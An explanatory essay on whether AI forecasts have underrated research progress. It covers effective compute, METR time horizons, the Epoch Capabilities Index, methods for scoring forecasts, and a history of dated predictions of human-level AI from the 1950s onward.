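# Have AI Timelines Underestimated Human Ingenuity and Research Effort?

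## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It may be a single date or a set of probabilities over dates. Researchers have published timelines since the 1950s, and some have been too early and others too late. In the 1960s leading researchers expected human-level AI within a generation, but it did not arrive in that time. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, had given a 2.3% chance in 2022. The figure comes from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of a tournament it ran.

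One common explanation for errors of this kind is that forecasters underrate future research. They judge how far the methods of their own day will go, and give too little weight to what people will invent in the meantime and to how much AI will help them. It is hard to see how this bias alone could explain both misses, because underrating research should lead to dates that are too late, and the dates forecast in the 1960s were too early.

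This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a forecast date combines several guesses. A forecaster may underrate the research to come and still name too early a date, by underrating the difficulty of the problem even more. But it does mean we need to track whether each forecast was too early or too late. A forecast is too early if its date passes before the event happens, which means the forecaster overestimated progress, and too late if the event happens before that date, which means the forecaster underestimated it. The two kinds of error partly cancel when averaged together, which can make forecasters look about right on average when hardly any of them were.

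Forecasts that give probabilities take more care to judge than forecasts that give dates. Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence of bias. A run of surprises in the same direction would be much stronger evidence.

The early timelines are the predictions of the 1950s to the 1990s and the forecasts of roughly 2000 to 2022, which include surveys, tournaments and numerical models. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth, written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon (Bender, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposal rested on a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its list of research topics included self-improvement by machines, so forecasters could have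 considered from the beginning that AI might help build better AI.

Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, but individual forecasts define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can match or outdo people at most economically valuable work across many fields. The definition used by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, requires AI to surpass top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

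The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording the same question moved answers by another ten to fifteen years. So when two forecasts disagree, or a newer forecast gives an earlier date than the one before it, the difference may come entirely from definitions or wording rather than from opinions about research.

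### Three claims in one

The charge that forecasters underrate research runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Forecasters may underrate:

- (a) the ideas that people will have;
- (b) the growth in the number of people and experiments;
- (c) the speed-up that comes from AI-assisted research.

The first of these is about human ingenuity, in the sense of the new ideas that people get out of a given amount of research effort. Research effort itself is a quantity of work: people, hours, experiments and, increasingly, AI labour. Very roughly,

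new ideas = research effort × ideas per unit of effort,

and a forecaster can get either factor wrong. Suppose someone expects a field of 1,000 researchers to produce 100 useful advances over a decade, and it produces 200. If the field stayed the same size, its people were twice as inventive as expected, and (a) is the right diagnosis. If the field averaged 2,000 researchers, each of them was exactly as inventive as expected. The mistake was then about hiring, and a look at budgets and student numbers might have prevented it. It is also possible for the two factors to move in opposite directions, with effort growing quickly while each researcher finds less. In that case (b) would be correct and (a) would be the reverse of the truth.

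Part (c) differs from (b) in where the extra effort comes from. Companies have to hire people, but AI progress itself produces AI labour, so progress can lead to further progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this research feedback loop into steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop can weaken at any step. For instance, extra labour may achieve little if researchers are short of computing power for their experiments.

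Davidson also points out a trade-off that affects the split between (a) and (c). In Davidson's account, some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, notably through reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), and would have happened without any increase in effort. Someone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI labour is responsible must give more credit to what each unit of effort yields, because the same acceleration can't be attributed in full to both.

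All three may also be wrong. AI may have beaten a forecast because companies spent more on computers than the forecaster expected.

### The inputs, and effective compute

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, that specialised chips perform to train it. It depends on how much money the developer spends and how much computation each dollar buys. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses investment and chip price-performance to calculate the "physical FLOP" available in a given year. It then adjusts that figure for algorithmic progress.

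Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability. The phrase suggests cleverer algorithms, but the usual measurements also pick up gains from better data, and for that reason Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the name "software progress". Multiplying the two kinds of gain gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from algorithmic progress.

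If a developer doubles its budget and chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar, training compute rises fourfold. If better methods and data also make training three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold, and the new model should perform like one trained with the old methods and data on twelve times the original compute. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the increase in compute accounts for about 56% of that gain and the increase in efficiency for about 44%.

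That last calculation is a small example of how to divide a surprise between computing power and research. A forecaster who expected the efficiency gain but only a doubling of compute would have predicted a sixfold rise. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of two because the forecaster underestimated compute, not human ingenuity.

The division is less clean in practice. The formula uses the same efficiency gain for models of every size, but some methods are scale-dependent improvements, meaning that their advantage over the old method grows with training compute. Part of what looks like a gain from new ideas therefore comes from running an old idea on more chips. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, also complicates the division. It reduces the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has but, as Epoch AI notes,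 doesn't let anyone reach a higher ability with the same compute.

Algorithmic progress doesn't measure ingenuity, even when it is estimated correctly. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and an improvement bought this way owes a good deal to effort and money. The inputs also overlap, because experiments run on chips. A company that buys more chips can train larger models and also try more ideas.

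### Two yardsticks of ability

Effective compute describes what goes in. For what comes out, much of the recent evidence uses one of two measures.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task several times, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

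The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI agent takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who come to each task without background, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours.

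The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But these doublings don't necessarily represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

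Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used this measure in a forecast that turned out to be too late. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, though the uncertainty ran from 5 hours to 66 because METR had few tasks that long. In November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), using a suite that included longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The change of suite makes the comparison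 rough, but progress had clearly passed Cotra's median weeks before the end of the year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a different approach and combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. Individual benchmarks stop being informative once models score near 100%, so no single test can track progress for long. The index gets round this with a method from educational testing, which lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core equation:

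expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a difficulty of about 145, a model at 140 should get 25% and one at 150 should get 72%.

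The numbers have no absolute meaning. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so researchers can compare ability with compute afterwards and estimate how much of the variation in ability is not explained by compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same approach to estimate algorithmic progress and look for sudden accelerations. The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, and some developers train their models for those tests.

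### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI has advanced a long way by these measures. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard math problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of important open math problems by October. AI also contributes to its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic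 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

None of this amounts to AGI as defined above. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of the results useful. The models are strongest where a computer can check the answer and weaker at work that calls for judgment, such as choosing a research direction. That weakness matters a good deal for part (c).

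Forecasters still disagree widely about what comes next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, within a year. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports similar expectations from other experts. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, whereas the LEAP panel's median, under the demanding definition given earlier, was 2050, as Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the extrapolations because, at an 80% success rate, the horizons they imply are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measures on its internal work, and 41 times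 as long as Google's. Different definitions explain some of this disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues found that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

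## How to tell whether a forecast missed because of research effort

AI can beat a forecast even if the forecaster judged research correctly. Anyone who blames the miss on research has to show four things. An outsider must be able to check the forecast, or at least some of its inputs. The error must have a direction. It must come from misjudging research rather than spending, chips or how fast people adopt AI. And it must recur across independent forecasts, since a single miss may be bad luck.

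Many published predictions contain little that an outsider can check. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which only 95 gave a timeline. Even a dated prediction may be too vague to check. One author predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and readers have to work out for themselves what would count as one.

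AGI forecasts are harder to assess because AGI has not arrived. As Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record at predicting it, and a good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over. A forecast of AGI by 2020 was too early, but nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2060 is too late, so a tally of failed AGI forecasts will contain only overestimates of progress, whatever the forecasters' real bias. Evidence of underestimation has to come from narrower milestones or from inputs. For example, if someone expects AGI once computers reach a certain speed and uses the trend in chips to predict when that will happen, we can check their guess about chips now, but not their guess about the speed AGI needs.

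### Direction, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest measure with a direction is the signed error:

signed error = forecast date − actual date.

A forecast's signed error is positive if the forecast was too late and negative if it was too early. If three forecasts miss by +9, −8 and +2 years, the average miss is more than six years, but the average signed error is only +1 year. These forecasters are inaccurate but show hardly any sign of bias.

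In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) looked at 16 numerical questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, such as how many machines would pass a certain benchmark. Progress was faster than forecast (or safety was lower, which Dillon counted on the same side) on eight questions and slower on the other eight. The forecasters were far too sure of themselves in both directions, since only two answers fell inside the range to which they had given a 50% chance, when about eight should have.

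For yes-or-no questions the usual standard is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which they give a 30% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. In its modern form, which halves Brier's original figures, the score for one forecast is

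(p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Take a forecaster who gave 10% to a milestone that then happened. The score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very bad. But had the milestone not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.01, and events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. So we need more of the forecaster's answers. Say there were ten, all at 10%:

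- If one milestone happened, the average score is 0.09, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect.
- If three happened, the average is 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time.

Even the second result isn't conclusive. If the forecaster's probabilities were right and the milestones were independent, three or more of them would still happen about 7% of the time.

The Brier score doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. A 10% forecast for an event that happens and a 90% forecast for one that doesn't both score 0.81. Subtracting the average forecast probability from the share of events that happened shows the direction. If ten milestones had an average forecast of 10% and three happened, the difference is 30% − 10% = +20 percentage points, which means the forecasts underestimated progress.

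Dillon's results show why both are worth calculating. On 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments, the Metaculus forecasts had a Brier score of 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 that perfectly calibrated forecasters would expect. But the forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did. The forecasters had overestimated progress, which the Brier score did not show. Dillon put the chance of a count that low at 2.5% if the forecasts were right and the questions independent. The true chance is probably higher, since AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together.

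Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that judging them by calibration can even penalise useful ones. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better. The actual forecaster could partly tell the wet occasions from the dry ones, and scored about 0.10.

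### Forecasts that have not finished

If ten milestones each have a median forecast date of 2030 and three happen by the end of 2026, those three are years early and the other seven are not yet late. Someone who counts only the milestones that have happened will find three forecasts that underestimated progress and none that overestimated it.

But a median of 2030 means that the forecaster expected about half the milestones to come before then, some of them well before. The median doesn't determine how many should have arrived by 2026, which depends on how widely the forecaster spread the probability around 2030. If each milestone had a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2026, the forecaster expected three arrivals. If each had a 5% chance, the forecaster expected an average of half an arrival, and three or more would happen only about 1% of the time.

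*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows how strong this effect can be. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. At every check before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. This apparent bias vanished once all the deadlines had passed. In real Metaculus data, only 35 of 2,018 events had come true before a deadline that was still in the future. Including them raised the frequency of events at a given forecast by about 1.5 percentage points.

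Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened. That discards data, and for forecasts about 2040 it means waiting until 2040. Asking forecasters for a probability for each year is better. Then all ten milestones, including the seven that have not happened, can help test what the forecaster expected by 2026.

Dillon did a rough version of this for AI, using 41 Metaculus questions that asked when something would happen. Forecasters had given eleven of the events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time Dillon checked, and their probabilities implied that at least 5.75 of the eleven should have happened. Four had, which suggests that forecasters overestimated progress, although the numbers are small and one of the missing events had arguably occurred. Looking only at the seven events that had occurred across all 41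 questions would have suggested a strong tendency to underestimate progress, because six of them came earlier than predicted.

### Other ways to miscount

Famous predictions are a poor sample of what people believed, because predictions tend to become famous for being bold or for failing memorably. Armstrong and colleagues also note some evidence that experts who publish predictions hold different opinions from the rest of their field. The safest course is to choose the forecasts before looking at how they turned out, for instance by taking every answer to a survey.

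A long list of missed forecasts can also be much weaker evidence than it looks, because the misses may all have the same cause. A generally better model will raise scores in mathematics, coding and science at once. Epoch AI, in *Benchmark correlations*, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores across 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks.

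There is a standard formula for how much such evidence is worth. If n errors are equally variable and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ten benchmark forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8. Adding more benchmarks would never bring it above 2. The 0.5 is invented, because the correlation that matters is the one between forecast errors, and Epoch AI and Zhu measured the one between scores. Scores correlate partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, which a forecaster may well have expected. But when Zhu removed the effect of release date, the share of the leading factor fell by only about 15 percentage points, from 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common. Benchmarks do differ somewhat, since Zhu could usually predict scores on one benchmark from the others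 better with several factors than with one. Still, ten benchmark surprises in the same year are probably worth little more than one.

The forecasters may not be independent either. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they can easily make the same mistake.

A forecast can be misjudged if its definitions change before anyone checks it. A forecaster who predicted an AI that could pass as human in a short conversation was not wrong if critics later demand a long one. An event can also happen in substance but fail to meet the question's wording. Dillon mentions a case in which an AI met the technical conditions of a question, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, as the question required. In other cases, performance on a task had not improved as much as forecasters expected, apparently because nobody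 had tried to improve it. Neither kind of miss is much evidence of how hard the research was.

Inventions look more foreseeable once they exist, so it is tempting to blame forecasters for leaving them out. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where steady work will reliably reach the goal, from "insight", where somebody has to have a new idea. People can often forecast grind quite well. For insight, they gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was unsolved when they wrote, and asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. Once somebody has solved such a problem, it is easy to tell a story in which the solution was bound to come when it did. A fair test of an old forecast uses only what the forecaster could have known at the time. It also uses the prediction as written then, since people tend to remember their own predictions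 as better than they were.

### The substitution test

If a forecast passes all these checks and was clearly too late, the next step is to find out why. If it came from an explicit model, we can do this directly by replacing one input with its observed value, leaving everything else unchanged, and rerunning the model to see how far the date moves.

Statisticians have long used the same idea. *Forecasting with regression*, from the textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, distinguishes ex-ante forecasts, which use only information available in advance, from ex-post forecasts, which use the actual values of the inputs. If the ex-post forecast is much better, the model was reasonable but the forecaster guessed its inputs poorly. If it is just as bad, the model is at fault. The later data may replace only the inputs, because refitting the model to the outcome would make the test worthless.

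In climate science, for example, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature from the 1970s onwards. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. Some of the others were wrong because modelers misjudged future emissions, which depend more on economics and politics than on physics. So the researchers compared how much warming each model gave for a given change in greenhouse gases and other drivers. By that standard, 14 of the 17 agreed with observations.

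This AI example uses invented numbers. In 2015 a forecaster assumes that a milestone needs 30 doublings of effective compute, roughly a billion-fold increase. Effective compute is the product of spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so the doublings of these three factors add up to the total.

| Input | Doublings per year, forecast | Doublings per year, actual |
|---|---|---|
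| Spending | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Effective compute | 1.5 | 3.0 |

At 1.5 doublings a year, the milestone should take 20 years and arrive in 2035, but it arrives in 2025. Correcting only the growth of spending raises the total to 2.5 doublings a year and moves the forecast to 2027. Correcting only the growth of algorithmic efficiency raises the total to 2 doublings a year and moves the forecast to 2030.

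Correcting spending alone moves the date by eight years, and correcting efficiency alone moves it by five. Together these make 13 years, more than the ten-year error, because the number of years saved by one input depends on how fast the others are growing. If we correct spending first, correcting efficiency afterwards saves only another two years. Someone could therefore use the same numbers to attribute two years of the error to research if they want to play it down, or five if they want to play it up.

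### Dividing the error with logarithms

Logarithms avoid this problem, because they turn multiplied inputs into a sum. For each input, take the ratio of its actual to its forecast value at a fixed date. Then

log(total error) = log(spending error) + log(chip error) + log(efficiency error).

By 2025 spending is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times higher than the forecaster expected, chips are as expected, and efficiency is 2⁵ = 32 times higher. Effective compute is 1,024 × 32 = 32,768 times higher, or 15 doublings. Spending supplies ten of those doublings and efficiency five. Efficiency therefore accounts for a third of the error, whichever input we correct first. (Averaging the two orders of correction in years gives nearly the same answer, 3.5 years out of ten.)

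The same arithmetic can estimate algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the growth of METR's time horizon, works out how much effective compute would have had to grow to produce it, and subtracts the growth in training compute. The remainder is algorithmic progress by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. Because the estimate is a remainder, any error in the other figures, such as the growth in compute or how much compute helps, will make the contribution of research look larger or smaller than it was.

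Algorithmic progress depends on research effort as well as ingenuity, so even an accurate estimate of how much of a forecast's miss came from efficiency doesn't show whether the forecaster underrated ingenuity. We could separate effort from ideas per unit of effort by taking logarithms again, but only if the forecaster stated how much effort they expected.

If a company's extra spending also paid for experiments that led to better methods, then substituting spending alone understates its effect. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, so the forecast itself may have affected spending. Forecasts can also miss for less obvious reasons. Dillon found that one Metaculus forecast went badly wrong because bitcoin mining had pushed up the price of the chips used for AI.

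Sometimes a forecast is still wrong after all its inputs are replaced with their true values. In that case, the forecaster misjudged the structure of the problem, for instance how much effective compute the milestone needed. Whether that counts as underrating research is partly a judgment call, because the milestone may have been easier than it looked.

Forecasts that turned out right are worth testing too. Several climate models of the 1970s overstated how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide but left out every other influence, and the two mistakes roughly cancelled. Similarly, an AI forecaster could overestimate spending, underestimate algorithmic progress, and still get the date right. A study that looked only at missed forecasts would not find that underestimate.

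### What to compare the forecast with

A claim of bias also needs a comparison, because any forecaster would have missed some developments. The obvious comparison is a simple trend. Past inventions produced the trend in algorithmic efficiency, so extending it assumes that researchers will keep inventing at the same rate. Suppose efficiency has doubled every year and a forecaster expects it to double every two years from now on. If it keeps doubling every year, the forecaster gave too little weight to research progress that was visible in the data. If it starts doubling every six months, the forecaster's error is larger, but extending the trend would also have missed the speedup, so only part of the error comes from underestimating the existing rate of progress.

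The other comparison is with the same people's forecasts about other technologies. If their forecasts for batteries and gene therapies are also several years too late, they are probably cautious about technology in general, and a special blindness to AI research would be an odd explanation for their AI forecasts. On questions of all kinds, forecasters usually seem to make the opposite error. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that users of the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. If a group with that tendency still underestimated the chance of AI milestones, that would be much better evidence that people underrate AI research in particular.

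## Dated predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to the 2010s

Several founders of AI research published dates for human-level AI, and almost all of those dates have passed. The founders left no numerical models whose inputs we could update with later data.

The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 estimates research effort but gives no date for human-level AI. The organisers asked for ten people for two months, or 20 person-months, to work on language, abstraction, problem solving and self-improving machines, and expected a significant advance on at least one of these by the end of the summer. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this was sensible at the time. Computers already did calculations that people regarded as highly skilled, and nobody had much reason to suspect that parsing English would be harder. One could still have objected that the machines were tiny. Rochester, one of the organisers,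 had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected intelligence from such a computer was assuming that most of the brain's processing is unnecessary.

In 2006 McCarthy gave a shorter explanation for the workshop's disappointing results: "AI is harder than we thought." Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the remark in a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He tracked down the original texts of many early predictions, some of which are less extravagant than their reputation suggests.

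### The founders' dates

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), which Simon had delivered as a banquet speech to operations researchers in November 1957. They expected that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", which was so loosely worded that the prediction could hardly fail.

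They justified their predictions by citing recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", in a passage that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. They admitted that there were still very few successful programs. One proved theorems in logic, one learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and another played a fair game of checkers. But they believed they already had the central idea, the elements of a theory of how people solve messy problems, and that the rest would follow quickly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after their deadline and with vastly more computing power than anyone had in the 1950s. Computers have since proved important new theorems too, but none had done so by 1967.

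The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in 1958 with a rule for anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions" (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*, 2019). Bellman was presumably joking, but the early record probably does underrepresent skeptics. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications give no timeline, and he suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it.

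Simon's best-known forecast, made in 1960 but often dated to 1965, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. This doesn't seem to weaken the forecast, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, and people could have one even if machines could do every job. Simon explicitly separated the two points, predicting full ability "technologically" and a continuing human role "economically". Read literally, the technological prediction was at least 46 years too early as of the end of 2026.

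In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 he had moved his guess from 1978 to 1994, give or take ten years.

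Good expected the first capable machine to design better ones, a process now known as an intelligence explosion, and to take over all the problems of science. This help with research would begin only once people had built the first such machine, which Good thought they were close to doing. In 1962, Good argued that the main difficulty was matching the intelligence of a small lizard. After that, matching a baby would cost many times more, and matching Newton only a little more than a baby. On this view, nearly all the invention is needed at the start, and later progress depends on money.

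Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". If a generation is 30 years, the second forecast ran out in 1997. Minsky did not think hardware was the main obstacle. In a 1961 panel discussion, he called it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704, so anyone who thinks the 704 might reach human-level intelligence must expect enormous gains from better programming.

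In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, Brad Darrach attributed a more extreme forecast to Minsky, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive "in from three to eight years". This forecast probably doesn't belong in the record. Minsky denied having said it, other researchers accused Darrach of inventing quotations, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong.

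Even without that quotation, the founders' errors all came from expecting too much of research. They thought a few years of clever work by a small number of people on slow computers would achieve what researchers only partly achieved over the following decades.

### The doubters

Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth organisers, was more cautious. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, whose individual components did not perform simple, easily described functions. This describes the neural networks behind today's AI fairly well. He warned that such a machine could be very difficult to invent and might require deep insights.

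Two years later Shannon described almost exactly the bias that people now attribute to AI forecasters. Shannon wrote that "we are inclined to extrapolate into the future along a straight line", while science tends to grow exponentially and goes through sudden changes we can't foresee, so our predictions are usually far too conservative. Yet in the same article Shannon put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they came at all. So far, that caution has held up much better than Simon's and Minsky's dates.

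The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He claimed that early successes in AI tended to be followed by lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of the time would fade in the same way. He also thought that decent chess programs were still a long way off and that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of ordinary language and the importance of context. Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser expected a poor argument but was impressed, and guesses that the critique would have been persuasive even to a reader in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues, however, think people then had good reason to find it implausible, because Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting the specialists, and most outsiders who do that are wrong.

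Dreyfus's long-run predictions were much less accurate. He suggested in the report that the limit of what computers could do might be near. His answer to what anyone could do at the time towards building intelligent machines was "Nothing directly", and he placed his long-run hopes in non-digital machines. By 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could point to digital computers that beat every human at chess, produced understandable translations of most passages, and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which depends on ambiguous clues. Today's digital systems solve open problems in mathematics.

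Dreyfus has a partial defence because, as Muehlhauser notes, he often wrote "digital computer" when his argument concerned computers programmed with the symbolic methods of the time, which manipulate explicit rules and symbols. But on that reading, he is probably the best early example of the bias toward underestimating human ingenuity and research effort. He judged accurately how far the existing methods would go but, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, failed to foresee that researchers would develop new methods to overcome the problems. The founders made the opposite mistake, which was the more serious one for several decades.

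### Was the field repeatedly overoptimistic?

Muehlhauser reviewed several histories of AI and the original predictions, and found one wave of optimism about human-level AI, from roughly 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, in part because they had learned from the earlier failures. These findings contradict the popular story that AI researchers have promised human-level AI in twenty years every year since Dartmouth. If that story were true, it would be a good reason to move any current forecast later.

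The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task, rather than human-level AI. Companies were buying these systems, and one that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, to warn each other against raising expectations too high.

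By then some of the founders had revised their predictions. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy started the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that it would take between five and 500 years, and that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In this report's terms, he thought the missing input was ideas, and he no longer tried to predict when they would come.

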